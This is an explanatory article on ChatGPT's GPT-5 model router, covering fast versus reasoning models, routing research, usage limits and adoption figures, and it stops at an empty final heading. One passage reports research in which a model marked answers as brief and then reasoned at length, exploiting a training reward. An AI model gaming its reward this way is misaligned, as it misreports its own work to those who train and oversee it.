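# GPT-5's model router and automatic reasoning in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

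## ChatGPT before GPT-5: fast models, reasoning models and who could use them

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. It replies to users' messages with a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. By the summer of 2025 ChatGPT offered several models, and paying users chose among them from a menu. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced most of that choice with GPT-5, in which a component called a router sent each message either to a quick model or to a slower one that works through a problem before it answers. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, reported that about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later withdrew the router's automatic choice, in December 2025 for its Free and Go plans and in September 2026 for Plus and Pro, and kept automatic routing only for safety.

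### Two kinds of model

A fast model starts writing its answer at once, as did GPT-4o, the default in ChatGPT before GPT-5. Before answering, a reasoning model writes intermediate text in which it breaks the problem into steps, tries an approach, checks it and perhaps drops it for another.

Reasoning models can answer some prompts that faster models get wrong, such as "How many words are in your response to this prompt?" *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) lists this among the examples that programmer Simon Willison collected, on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, of prompts that failed on GPT-4o but worked on o1-preview. A model that writes from left to right without preparation has to commit to a number before it has finished the sentence, whereas a model with room to draft can try a sentence, count the words and correct the number before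 the user sees anything. o1-preview took ten seconds and correctly answered, "There are seven words in this sentence."

OpenAI taught its models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%. o1-preview, the early version released to users, solved about 45%. o1 was also more accurate when it spent longer on a problem. Human raters who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks, so reasoning brought no clear benefit for much of what people ask a chatbot.

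Reasoning always made answers slower and more expensive to produce. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes computing power and time. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the intermediate text runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer. Developers cannot see these tokens but pay for them as output. According to the documentation that Willison quoted in 2024, waits could range from a few seconds to several minutes. Smaller reasoning models shortened the wait but did not remove it. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini, released in January 2025, took 7.7 seconds on average, compared with about 10 for its predecessor, o1-mini.

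How much of a reasoning model's extra computation is wasted depends on the question. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked a set of models for the sum of 2 and 3, and the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 solutions in a row, although the first was correct and took only 39 of the 901 tokens. Results on whole test sets are more telling. On elementary-school word problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about five times as many tokens as the conventional Llama-3.3-70B and scored 1.5 percentage points higher (97.1% against 95.6%). On high-school competition problems it also used about five times as many, but scored 21 points higher (96.4% against 75.4%). These numbers are only a rough guide to what reasoning itself contributes, because the models differ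 in other ways too, and a conventional model specialised in mathematics closed about half of the second gap. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that reasoning models averaged about 6,780 tokens on basic mathematics, against 378 for standard models, and did worse.

None of these were OpenAI's own models, but the company's advice to developers fits the pattern. Its *Reasoning best practices* calls reasoning models "the planners" and fast models "the workhorses", recommends the fast ones where speed and cost matter most, and says most applications will combine the two. A developer can build that division of labour into a program once, whereas a ChatGPT user had to choose a model message by message.

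### The model picker of mid-2025

What users could choose depended on their ChatGPT plan, or tier, and each tier had its own models and usage limits. Individuals could use Free, Plus for $20 a month or Pro for $200 a month. Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* confirms these prices for August 2025. Team, Enterprise and Edu were for organisations. The GPT-5 announcement does not mention the Go plan, which OpenAI's notes from 2026 group with Free.

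On the paid tiers the choice sat in the model picker, a drop-down menu. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record how it filled up over the first half of 2025. These are the five models that GPT-5 would replace:

| Model | Kind | Added to ChatGPT | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fast | May 2024 | Every tier; Free up to a usage limit |
| GPT-4.5 | Fast | 27 February 2025 | Pro first, other paid tiers afterwards |
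| o3 | Reasoning | 16 April 2025 | Paid tiers |
| o4-mini | Reasoning, smaller | 16 April 2025 | Paid tiers; Free through a button |
| GPT-4.1 | Fast, strong at coding | 14 May 2025 | Paid tiers |

The menu for paying users also included GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini-high, which took longer to answer. From 10 June, Pro and Team users also had o3-pro, for questions worth waiting several minutes for. The names were little help in choosing a model. GPT-4o was a fast model, but the similarly named o4-mini was a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5, and o3 was the most capable reasoning model in the standard Plus menu, although o4-mini had the higher number.

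Free users had a simpler screen. They talked to GPT-4o until they reached its usage limit, then to GPT-4.1 mini. To get reasoning, they had to press a button beside the text box, and Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone* concluded that most of them did not know OpenAI had more capable models.

### Altman's roadmap of February 2025

When OpenAI introduced o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it told users that they would have to select the new models by hand at first, but said it was already working to let ChatGPT choose the right model for each prompt automatically (OpenAI, 2024).

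Five months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this a public plan in a post that Willison (2025) copied on 12 February 2025. Altman conceded that the company's range of models had become too complicated: "We hate the model picker as much as you do." He said GPT-4.5 would be the last OpenAI model without a chain of thought, the intermediate text described above. OpenAI would then merge the GPT series and its o-series reasoning models into systems that "know when to think for a long time or not". GPT-5 would be one such system and would include o3, which OpenAI would no longer release separately.

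The full text, which a user copied into the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*, also described what each tier would get. Free users could chat with GPT-5 as much as they liked "at the standard intelligence setting", as long as they did not abuse the service. A Plus subscription would give access to a more intelligent setting, and Pro to one above that. Altman did not define the standard setting or say whether it would include reasoning.

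Little of the roadmap came true as written. OpenAI did release o3 separately, in April. It added GPT-4.1, which does not reason, to ChatGPT in May, after GPT-4.5. And when GPT-5 arrived, free users had a usage limit after all. But OpenAI kept its aim of merging the families. When it announced o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, OpenAI (2025) still described its models as converging on one line that would combine reasoning with natural conversation.

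Half a year before anyone could test the router, some users in the forum thread objected to the plan itself. One wanted to always know which model was answering, and doubted that software that already misjudged when to draw a picture would pick models well. The same user expected that GPT-5 might sometimes give worse answers than GPT-4.5, especially to free users, because there would be reason to send them to weaker models. Another objection was that if "GPT-5" could mean several levels of ability, people comparing their experiences would no longer know whether they were talking about the same thing. Others had learned what to expect from each model and wanted to keep choosing for themselves.

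### Paying tiers first, with an exception for small models

Staged access means giving a new model to a small or selected group first and to others later. If the model has a fault or proves useful for doing harm, fewer people have it while the developer finds out and responds. Staging also spreads the demand for computing power over time. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive systems to the public and learning from their use, so that experience with one system can inform the safeguards for the next and people can adjust to the technology gradually. A company can follow this policy and still release each system to everyone on the same day, so ending staged access would not by itself end iterative deployment.

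OpenAI gave the AI Safety Institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom early access to a research version of o1-preview. On 12 September 2024, Plus and Team users received o1-preview, limited to 30 messages a week, and the smaller o1-mini, limited to 50. Enterprise and Edu users were due to get access a week later. OpenAI also planned to bring o1-mini to Free users but gave no date. Among developers, only accounts that had spent at least $1,000 could use the models at first. Within five days, OpenAI had raised the limits to 50 messages a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini.

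OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, in a similar way in February 2025. It called the model a research preview, offered it to Pro users first and said it wanted to understand the model's strengths and limitations and see unexpected uses, which is close to a description of iterative deployment. The order of access is less clearly a precaution. A subscription price keeps the first group small, but it selects people by what they will pay, and OpenAI gave no safety reason in the o1-preview announcement for starting with Plus and Team users.

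Free users never received o1-mini, but OpenAI released its successor, o3-mini, to the Free, Plus, Team and Pro tiers on the same day, 31 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Free users could use o3-mini by pressing "Reason" under the text box or regenerating an answer. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first time it had made a reasoning model available to free users in ChatGPT. Plus and Team users could send o3-mini 150 messages a day, and Pro users had unlimited access. OpenAI did not publish the limit for free users, but TechRadar guessed in *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz* that it was a handful of messages an hour. In April, o4-mini replaced o3-mini, and free users could again use the new model from the first day, through a button now labelled "Think". The larger o3 was available only on the paid tiers.

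Goldman was therefore wrong to write that GPT-5's release was the first time free users would have access to one of OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's own posts date that access to January, as did Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) at the time. Altman's later figure for free users who used reasoning on a given day before GPT-5, under 1%, also implies that some of them could. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* was more careful, saying that GPT-5 would probably be the first exposure to reasoning models for tens of millions of people. Free users had been able to ask for a small reasoning model for six months before GPT-5, a flagship release that reached Free and paid tiers together and could apply reasoning without being asked.

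### The announcement of 7 August 2025

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented GPT-5 as one system with three main parts: a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model (GPT-5 thinking) for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time. Smaller "mini" versions would take over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI described this setup as temporary and planned to combine the fast and reasoning models' abilities in a single model in the near future.

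GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default for signed-in users, and the withdrawal of GPT-4o in particular soon caused trouble. Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking in the model picker, or write something like "think hard about this" in the message to make sure the model reasoned. Pro users also received GPT-5 pro, which thinks for even longer.

The rollout to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users began that day, with Enterprise and Edu due the following week. OpenAI said that free and paid access differed in how much people could use GPT-5. Pro users had unlimited use, Plus users had much higher limits than free users, and free users who reached their limit were moved to GPT-5 mini. OpenAI also warned that full reasoning might take a few more days to reach free users, the largest group.

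## How the router chose between a fast answer and reasoning

ChatGPT's router chose before the user saw any of the answer. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the message, the need for tools, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI published little else about how the choice worked. Research on other routers helps explain it, because every router has to balance answer quality against cost.

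### One message through the system

Suppose someone who has been chatting about holidays asks ChatGPT for a train route through four countries that stays within a budget and avoids night trains. The light conversation so far might favour the fast model. But the route has to meet several conditions, and ChatGPT needs a web search to find current timetables, which might favour reasoning. The user has not asked for careful thought. The router has to choose a model quickly from these mixed signs, because the time it takes adds to the wait. If the user then asks about the weather in Vienna in June, the router chooses again and may pick the other model.

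This is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not disclose how the router measured complexity or how much weight it gave each input. The explicit request was probably the strongest of the four inputs, since OpenAI had told paying users that such a request would ensure reasoning.

The user's remaining allowance also affected which model answered. In its system card for GPT-5, a document about the models and their safety testing, OpenAI gave the models behind the router their own names and matched each with a predecessor:

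| Router's choice | Within the usage limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | gpt-5-main (successor to GPT-4o) | gpt-5-main-mini (successor to GPT-4o-mini) |
| Reasoning | gpt-5-thinking (successor to o3) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (successor to o4-mini) |

Developers building on GPT-5 could choose its reasoning models directly by name, so outsiders could test those models in bulk far more easily than they could test the router.

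Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, believed, but could not confirm, that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one message to different models and joined the results (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). This could leave small contradictions in the answer. OpenAI describes the router only as choosing which model to use. When one answer contradicts the next, a simpler explanation is that two different models may have written them.

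OpenAI kept training the router after release, using data on when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. A paying user who read a fast answer and then selected GPT-5 Thinking was in effect reporting a mistake. Free users could not select that model at launch, so they provided less of this evidence. Preferences can be used for questions that have no single right answer, although people may like an answer for its tone. Correctness is more reliable, but only for answers that someone can check, and OpenAI did not explain how it checked them.

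A user normally sees one answer, so usage data rarely show whether the other model would have done better. Researchers can find out by running the same question with and without reasoning. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that decides for itself whether to reason. It separates harmful errors, where the model skipped reasoning that would have produced the right answer, from wasteful ones, where it reasoned although a short answer would have been enough. OpenAI never published such a comparison for its router, the rate of either error, the router's architecture, or the threshold at which a message went to reasoning.

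### When reasoning is worth its cost

RouteLLM, which Isaac Ong and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early router with a published design. It chose between a strong, expensive model and a weaker, cheap one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the field, describes RouteLLM's central part as a predictor that estimates, for each message, the probability that the strong model would give the better answer. RouteLLM's developers trained the predictor on people's preferences between answers. The operator sets a threshold, and only messages with a probability above it go to the strong model. According to *When to Reason* (2025), RouteLLM cut costs substantially without losing accuracy on tests of conversation, general knowledge and elementary-school mathematics.

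Many later routers put the cost into the formula itself. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, give the usual form. For each message the router predicts the quality *q* and the cost *c* of every model's answer, and picks the model with the highest value of *q* − λ*c*. The weight λ (lambda) expresses how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. With only two models to choose from, the formula reduces to one comparison. The router should choose reasoning when

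*q*(reasoning) − *q*(fast) > λ × [*c*(reasoning) − *c*(fast)]

Reasoning is worth using when the expected gain in quality exceeds the weight times the extra resources used. An operator can count the user's waiting time as one of those resources. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router trained to predict this net benefit. Its developers ran questions with and without reasoning, compared performance and token use, and trained the router on the results. The router starts reasoning only if the predicted benefit exceeds a set threshold.

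The benefit of reasoning differs widely between models. *ActuBench* (2026) compares six models with and without reasoning on hard multiple-choice questions for actuaries. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13 points at 4.7 times the cost, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points. An operator can get *q* and *c* from measurements like these, but λ depends on what it can afford and how much it values a better answer.

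The rule also favours moderately hard questions over the hardest ones, which users might not expect. Wang and colleagues show this with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. If, to use invented numbers, a fast model has an ability of 0 and a reasoning model has an ability of 2, they answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly 27% and 73% of the time, so reasoning adds 46 percentage points. It adds only about 4 points on a question of difficulty 5, which both nearly always get wrong, or of difficulty −3, which both nearly always get right.

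A router that follows the rule may therefore leave the hardest questions with the fast model. Wang and colleagues think most users would rather have the stronger model try, even if it will probably fail, and they propose scoring routers accordingly. They present this as a judgement that other researchers can reject. It seems reasonable for ChatGPT, where a partly correct answer to a hard question can still be useful.

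### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose that 15 of every 100 messages need reasoning and 85 do not. A fast answer costs 1 unit and an answer with reasoning costs 10. A router's sensitivity is the share of the 15 that it sends to reasoning. Its specificity is the share of the 85 that it leaves with the fast model. All these figures are invented, and so are the two routers in the middle of this table:

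| Router | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sent to reasoning | Sent needlessly | Missed | Average cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the fast model | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Strict threshold | 50% | 98% | 9.2 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 1.83 |
| Lenient threshold | 80% | 90% | 20.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 2.85 |
| Everything to reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100 | 85 | 0 | 10.00 |

With the lenient threshold, the router sends 12 messages that need reasoning to the reasoning model, along with 8.5 that do not. It sends only one in ten easy messages there, but easy messages are so common that they make up about two fifths of the messages sent there.

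The stricter threshold cuts the average computation per message from the equivalent of 2.85 fast answers to 1.83, or by about 36%, but raises the number of missed messages per 100 from 3 to 7.5. The lenient threshold therefore uses the equivalent of about 102 more fast answers per 100 messages to prevent 4.5 misses, or roughly 23 per miss. An operator that thinks preventing a miss is worth more than that should choose the lenient threshold. Another operator with the same router might reasonably choose the strict one if it is short of computing power.

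Under the strict threshold, the misses would fall mostly on users who ask hard questions. Someone who asks for recipes may never notice the router, but someone who brings ChatGPT difficult programming problems all day would get a fast answer to half of them.

### What researchers found in other routers

*Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports error rates not far from those of the lenient router. Its router picked the better of fast and slow processing for 87.3% of questions, sent 8.2% to slow reasoning needlessly, and missed 4.5% that needed it. Many of the needless cases were factual questions that looked more complicated than they were. Over a third of the misses were questions whose difficulty an initial analysis did not show, and a router that judges only the question will struggle to catch those.

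Wang and colleagues reached a much less favourable result. In August 2026 they gave 800 benchmark questions on coding, mathematics, office work and five other categories to six commercial routers in 14 settings. They compared each with a router that chose randomly between a cheap model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and an expensive one (Claude Opus 5), in proportions that made the average cost the same. Every commercial router fell short of the random one, by between 1 and 10.5 percentage points, and only the smallest gap was within the margin of error. The commercial routers still did not beat the random router when it was limited to models they could also use.

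The invented lenient router catches 12 of the 15 messages that need reasoning, while a router that picked 20.5% of messages at random would catch about 3.

The results were poor partly because a question's difficulty had little effect on which model the commercial routers chose. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between a question's difficulty and the ability of the chosen model never exceeded 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from a given source to one model, easy and hard alike. In five settings, they tended to give questions with long answers to cheaper models, although such questions are usually harder. The formula encourages this because a long answer from an expensive model costs more.

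Wang and colleagues then built a router that did respond to difficulty, but it also did no better than chance. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Claude Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so even a perfect router could have gained little by choosing between them.

Wang and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's router, which may have done better than the commercial routers they tested. It chose between models from a single company and could use the rest of the conversation, whereas the commercial routers received isolated questions in English. OpenAI could also keep correcting it with feedback from an enormous number of users, and the gap between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models may have been wider than the gap between the models in the test. However, when a router changes models partway through a long conversation, the new model cannot reuse the previous model's work on the earlier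 messages, a difficulty the test left out. Given these findings, and without published error rates, it is unsafe to assume that OpenAI's router was good, though the findings do not prove that it was bad.

### The launch-day breakdown

The router failed on its first day. On 8 August, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

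Altman did not explain what had failed or which model answered in the meantime. The description fits a system that sent most or all messages to the fast model, as in the first row of the table above. In that case, 85 of 100 answers are as good as before, but every message that needs reasoning gets none. People who tested the new flagship with their hardest questions would have received answers from the fast model, the successor to GPT-4o, and judged GPT-5 by them.

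In the same post, Altman announced "interventions to how the decision boundary works", which he said should help users get the right model more often. The decision boundary separates messages that go to the fast model from those that go to reasoning. Repairing the broken autoswitcher would only have restored the router as OpenAI had designed it, so the change to the boundary implies that OpenAI also wanted the router to choose better when it was working.

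Altman did not say whether the new boundary sent more messages to reasoning or fewer. He wrote that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day, which might mean that more messages now went to reasoning, but the repair alone could have made it seem smarter. OpenAI may also have made the router more accurate without sending more messages to reasoning.

Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Without that information, users could not tell whether a poor answer came from a bad routing choice or from a mistake by the right model. Goldman reported that, by 12 August, OpenAI said it had fixed the faulty routing.

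### Did the router serve cost or advertising?

Some users thought the bad choices were deliberate. Six days after the launch, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis published a fuller commercial interpretation, *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*. They argued that the router was the real product of the release and that OpenAI had built it with free users in mind. Part of their argument was that OpenAI could serve people more cheaply by sending them to the mini models.

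Doug and colleagues also argued that the router could help OpenAI earn revenue. It already sorted messages by what they required, they wrote, and OpenAI needed to add only the commercial value of each message. A small model can explain why the sky is blue for almost nothing. A request for the best local lawyer in a drink-driving case, however, could bring a lawyer thousands of dollars. ChatGPT might therefore spend $50 on computing to research lawyers and contact them for the user, and OpenAI could take a share of the proceeds. Doug and colleagues thought such commissions were more likely than display advertisements. They cited OpenAI's hiring of Fidji Simo, who had helped Facebook make money from its app, and Altman's softening remarks about advertising as evidence of the company's intentions.

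OpenAI explained the router in terms of convenience and quality. Altman told journalists before the launch that the old menu was a "very confusing mess", according to Goldman, and the company said GPT-5 would reason when the response would benefit from it. OpenAI did not list commercial value among the router's inputs or revenue among its training signals.

OpenAI's account does not fully explain how computing power and waiting time affected the router's choices. If neither had mattered, the company could have sent every message to the reasoning model. Sending only some messages there reflects a judgment about how much computing power and waiting time a better answer is worth. OpenAI also switched users to mini models after they reached a usage limit, which shows that it was rationing capacity.

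The claim that the router existed mainly to save money is harder to support, because its effect on costs depends on which models people used before. Free users had been getting GPT-4o unless they pressed a button, which few did. Doug and colleagues themselves reported that the number of people reaching reasoning models rose sevenfold among free users and nearly 3.5-fold among paying users on the first day. The router probably raised OpenAI's costs for most of these people. It could have lowered costs for subscribers who had used o3 for everything, who were also the most likely to notice a weaker answer.

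OpenAI ended automatic switching for Free and Go users in December 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. If Gizmodo was right, the router had been costing OpenAI more than using a fast model by default would have.

Outsiders could never check how OpenAI weighed cost. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) shows how much that weight can change a router's choices. The researchers built a router that records its calculations and had it distribute the six steps of a customer-support process among five models. When they set the weight on cost to zero, the router assigned every step to one of two expensive models, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. At a weight of 0.5, it assigned two steps to the cheap Mistral Small 3.1. At the maximum weight, it assigned five steps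 to Mistral, including the calculation of refunds, although Mistral scored 0.51 for mathematical reasoning and Gemini scored 1.00.

Okamoto and colleagues argue that without such records a developer cannot tell sensible savings from a loss of quality caused by the budget. ChatGPT's users were in a worse position because they could not adjust the weight, and OpenAI could have changed it at any time without telling them.

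There is less evidence for the advertising argument. Doug and colleagues described what a router would make possible but offered no evidence that OpenAI's router ever estimated commercial value. Their prediction depended on free users, who were among the first to lose automatic switching. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* recorded the same change for Plus and Pro in September 2026. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI added a button to ChatGPT's product listings that lets shoppers see clothes on a photo of themselves. OpenAI could evidently develop shopping in ChatGPT without a router that chose between fast answers and reasoning.

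### Moving the decision inside one model

OpenAI had said from the start that it wanted to merge the fast and reasoning models. One advantage of a single model is that it can detect that a question is hard while working on it, whereas a separate router has to choose before the work begins. Other companies had already partly combined the two. A month before GPT-5 appeared, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) listed eight released models or model families with adaptive or hybrid reasoning, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3.

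*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing between a fast answer and reasoning, using six models and five tests of mathematics, science and programming. In one arrangement, a prompt told the model to judge the difficulty and adjust its reasoning as it answered. In another, the same model classified the problem in a separate step, like a router, and then solved it in the mode it had chosen. Five of the six models were more accurate when they decided as they answered. Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.6% with 12,400 tokens per answer, against 44.1% with 14,300 when it classified first. The much larger Kimi-K2.5 scored 80.8% against 77.8%, with the same number of tokens in both arrangements.

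Ning and colleagues also tried letting a model start with a fast answer and switch to reasoning if it showed signs of uncertainty. This was the most accurate of the three arrangements on three of the six models, but it used more tokens than constant reasoning on five. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B cut token use by 65% with separate routing, compared with 31% when the model decided as it answered.

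A single model that decides for itself how long to reason can also learn to decide badly. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a small model that began each answer with a marker for quick, brief or long reasoning. The training reward did not make the model keep to its choice, so it could mark an answer as brief and then reason at length. It also tended to use one mode at the expense of the others. The researchers had to set length limits for the modes and add incentives to keep all three in use. The finished model was more accurate per token than any fixed mode on two of three mathematics tests. On the third and hardest, it chose long reasoning almost every time.

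The model in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* also tended to reason too much. For the user, this is safer than reasoning too little, but it is expensive for a service as large as ChatGPT. In the worked example, needless reasoning makes up about 27% of the lenient router's total cost.

Keeping the models separate also has practical advantages. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a company with separate models can upgrade one without disturbing the others and avoid the expense of retraining one enormous model. The AI researcher Aiden Chaoyang He expected developers to alternate between linking specialised models and trying to consolidate them.

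OpenAI took a partial step towards consolidation in November 2025 with GPT-5.1 Instant, its new fast model. OpenAI said the model could select when to use reasoning before answering harder questions, while still responding quickly, a feature it calls adaptive reasoning. The router still chose between Instant and Thinking, but Instant could now add a little reasoning of its own. If the router wrongly classed a message as easy, Instant could still reason about it, though less than GPT-5.1 Thinking could.

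By October 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 in ChatGPT at settings from Instant to Extra High, with a version called Sol for Plus and Pro and one called Luna for Free and Go. GPT-6 can start its answer and add to it while it is still reasoning, so users no longer have to wait for the reasoning to finish. The GPT-6 name covers the range that GPT-5 split between two models, but Plus and Pro users who want more reasoning have to select it themselves.

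## How much reasoning free and paying users received

With GPT-5, anyone signed in to ChatGPT could get an answer from a reasoning model without asking for one. How often this happened depended on the router and on usage limits, which were far tighter for free users than for subscribers. OpenAI also changed how long its models reasoned before answering, so message counts only partly measure how much reasoning users received.

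### The limits at launch

OpenAI set out the first limits in a support document, which BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) summarised:

| Tier | Messages to GPT-5 | Messages to GPT-5 Thinking, at the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 every 5 hours | 1 a day |
| Plus | 80 every 3 hours | 200 a week |
| Pro and Team | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The unlimited plans came with guardrails against abuse, such as extracting data automatically, sharing an account or reselling access.

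The limit on GPT-5 covered ordinary messages, for which the router chose the model. Free and Plus users who reached it could continue chatting with the fallback model, GPT-5 mini. The limit on GPT-5 Thinking covered only messages for which the user had selected that model, so messages did not count towards it when the router switched to reasoning on its own. Plus users who had sent all 200 Thinking messages could not select the model again until the limit reset.

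Free users could receive reasoning more than once a day. They had no model picker and could request GPT-5 Thinking for only one message a day, but the router could send any of their ten GPT-5 messages to the reasoning model. Someone who asked ten questions in an afternoon could have received anywhere from ten reasoned answers, if the questions were hard mathematics, to none, if they were hard but looked easy. Free users had few ways to request reasoning when the router did not select it.

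It is hard to tell whether ten messages was more or less than free users had before, because OpenAI had never specified the limit for GPT-4o, according to PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users*.

### From 200 to 3,000 messages a week

Plus subscribers could compare their GPT-5 reasoning allowance with their earlier ones, and many disliked the change. *ChatGPT Plus User Limits, valid for 2025*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists the earlier allowances as 100 messages a week with o3, 100 a day with o4-mini-high and 300 a day with o4-mini. That is 2,900 reasoning messages a week, only 100 of them with the larger model. With GPT-5, OpenAI doubled the large-model allowance to 200 a week and removed the small models. This helped subscribers who had saved o3 for their hardest questions, but those who had used o4-mini all day lost up to 93% of the reasoning they could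 request and depended on the router for any more.

OpenAI relented within days. OpenAI researcher Eric Mitchell told Reddit users that the company "definitely" intended Plus users to have unlimited access to reasoning, PYMNTS reported. On 10 August Altman announced a large increase and promised that limits for every class of model would soon be higher than before GPT-5, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* (2025). The new limit was 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week, just above the old total of 2,900. That is about one message every three and a half minutes, day and night, so few people typing their own questions would have reached it.

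Subscribers who reached the 3,000-message limit moved to a smaller reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking mini. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that the router could still choose reasoning for them. It also reports that the limit on ordinary GPT-5 messages doubled to 160 every three hours.

Free users' limits did not change. Altman said OpenAI would give its computing power first to paying ChatGPT users, then to existing customers of its developer service, and then to improving the free tier. He also said OpenAI did not have the computing power to give Plus users even a few messages with GPT-5 pro. By mid-August, a Plus subscriber could request reasoning about 430 times as often as a free user.

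### How many people used reasoning

OpenAI appears to have published only one set of figures on how much people used reasoning models, rather than how much their limits allowed. Altman gave the figures in a post on 10 August, quoted by Willison (2025). The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

Of every 100 million free users on a given day, about 7 million used reasoning after the launch, up from fewer than 1 million before. This matched the share of Plus subscribers who used reasoning before GPT-5, when their paid plan let them choose from several reasoning models. Even after the launch, about three quarters of Plus users used no reasoning on a given day.

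The percentages are shares of users, and the share of messages that received reasoning could be much smaller. Suppose 100 free users send five messages each. If seven of them get one reasoned answer each, reasoning accounts for 7 of 500 messages, or 1.4%. If those seven get reasoning on every message, it accounts for 35, or 7%. Altman's figure fits either case. It also includes both people the router switched to reasoning and people who had asked for it, so it does not show how much of the rise the router caused.

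The timing makes the figures even harder to interpret, because they cover at most the first few days after GPT-5's release, and the router failed for part of the first day. Altman wrote on 8 August, in a post copied by Willison (2025), that the rollout was taking longer than planned. Free users who did not yet have GPT-5 could not benefit from its router, which would have lowered the 7% figure. Curiosity about a new model may have raised it, and there is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

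The first-day increases that Doug and colleagues reported match the ratios between Altman's percentages, so both probably come from the same data.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages from a sample of users into 53 categories of task and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. It did not report how many used reasoning. The 7% figure also dates from when free users still had automatic switching, which OpenAI ended for them four months after the launch.

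### Why 7% of 700 million is the wrong sum

Altman's 7% was a share of the free users on one day, and he did not give the size of that group in his post. It was smaller than ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, a count that included subscribers and everyone who used ChatGPT at least once in a week. Multiplying 7% by 700 million, which gives 49 million, would therefore overstate the number of free users who were reasoning with GPT-5.

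A daily share is also hard to convert into a weekly one. Suppose everyone in a group opens ChatGPT every day. If the same 7% use reasoning each day, the weekly share is also 7%. If each person has an independent 7% chance of using it each day, about 40% will have used it at least once by the end of the week. The actual weekly share depends on whether a few people used reasoning regularly or many used it occasionally, which OpenAI did not disclose.

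ChatGPT has gained a lot of users since then. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. The newest count, from a press briefing in early December 2026, is about 1.2 billion, of whom more than 100 million pay. Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) notes that the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February did not include business plans, so the number of paying users has not quite doubled. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts paying business users at more than 9 million in February. If OpenAI counts business users the same way now, the number of paying users grew by about 70%.

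About eleven in twelve weekly users therefore pay nothing, and the rules for the free tier determine how much reasoning most people can get.

### How long the model reasoned

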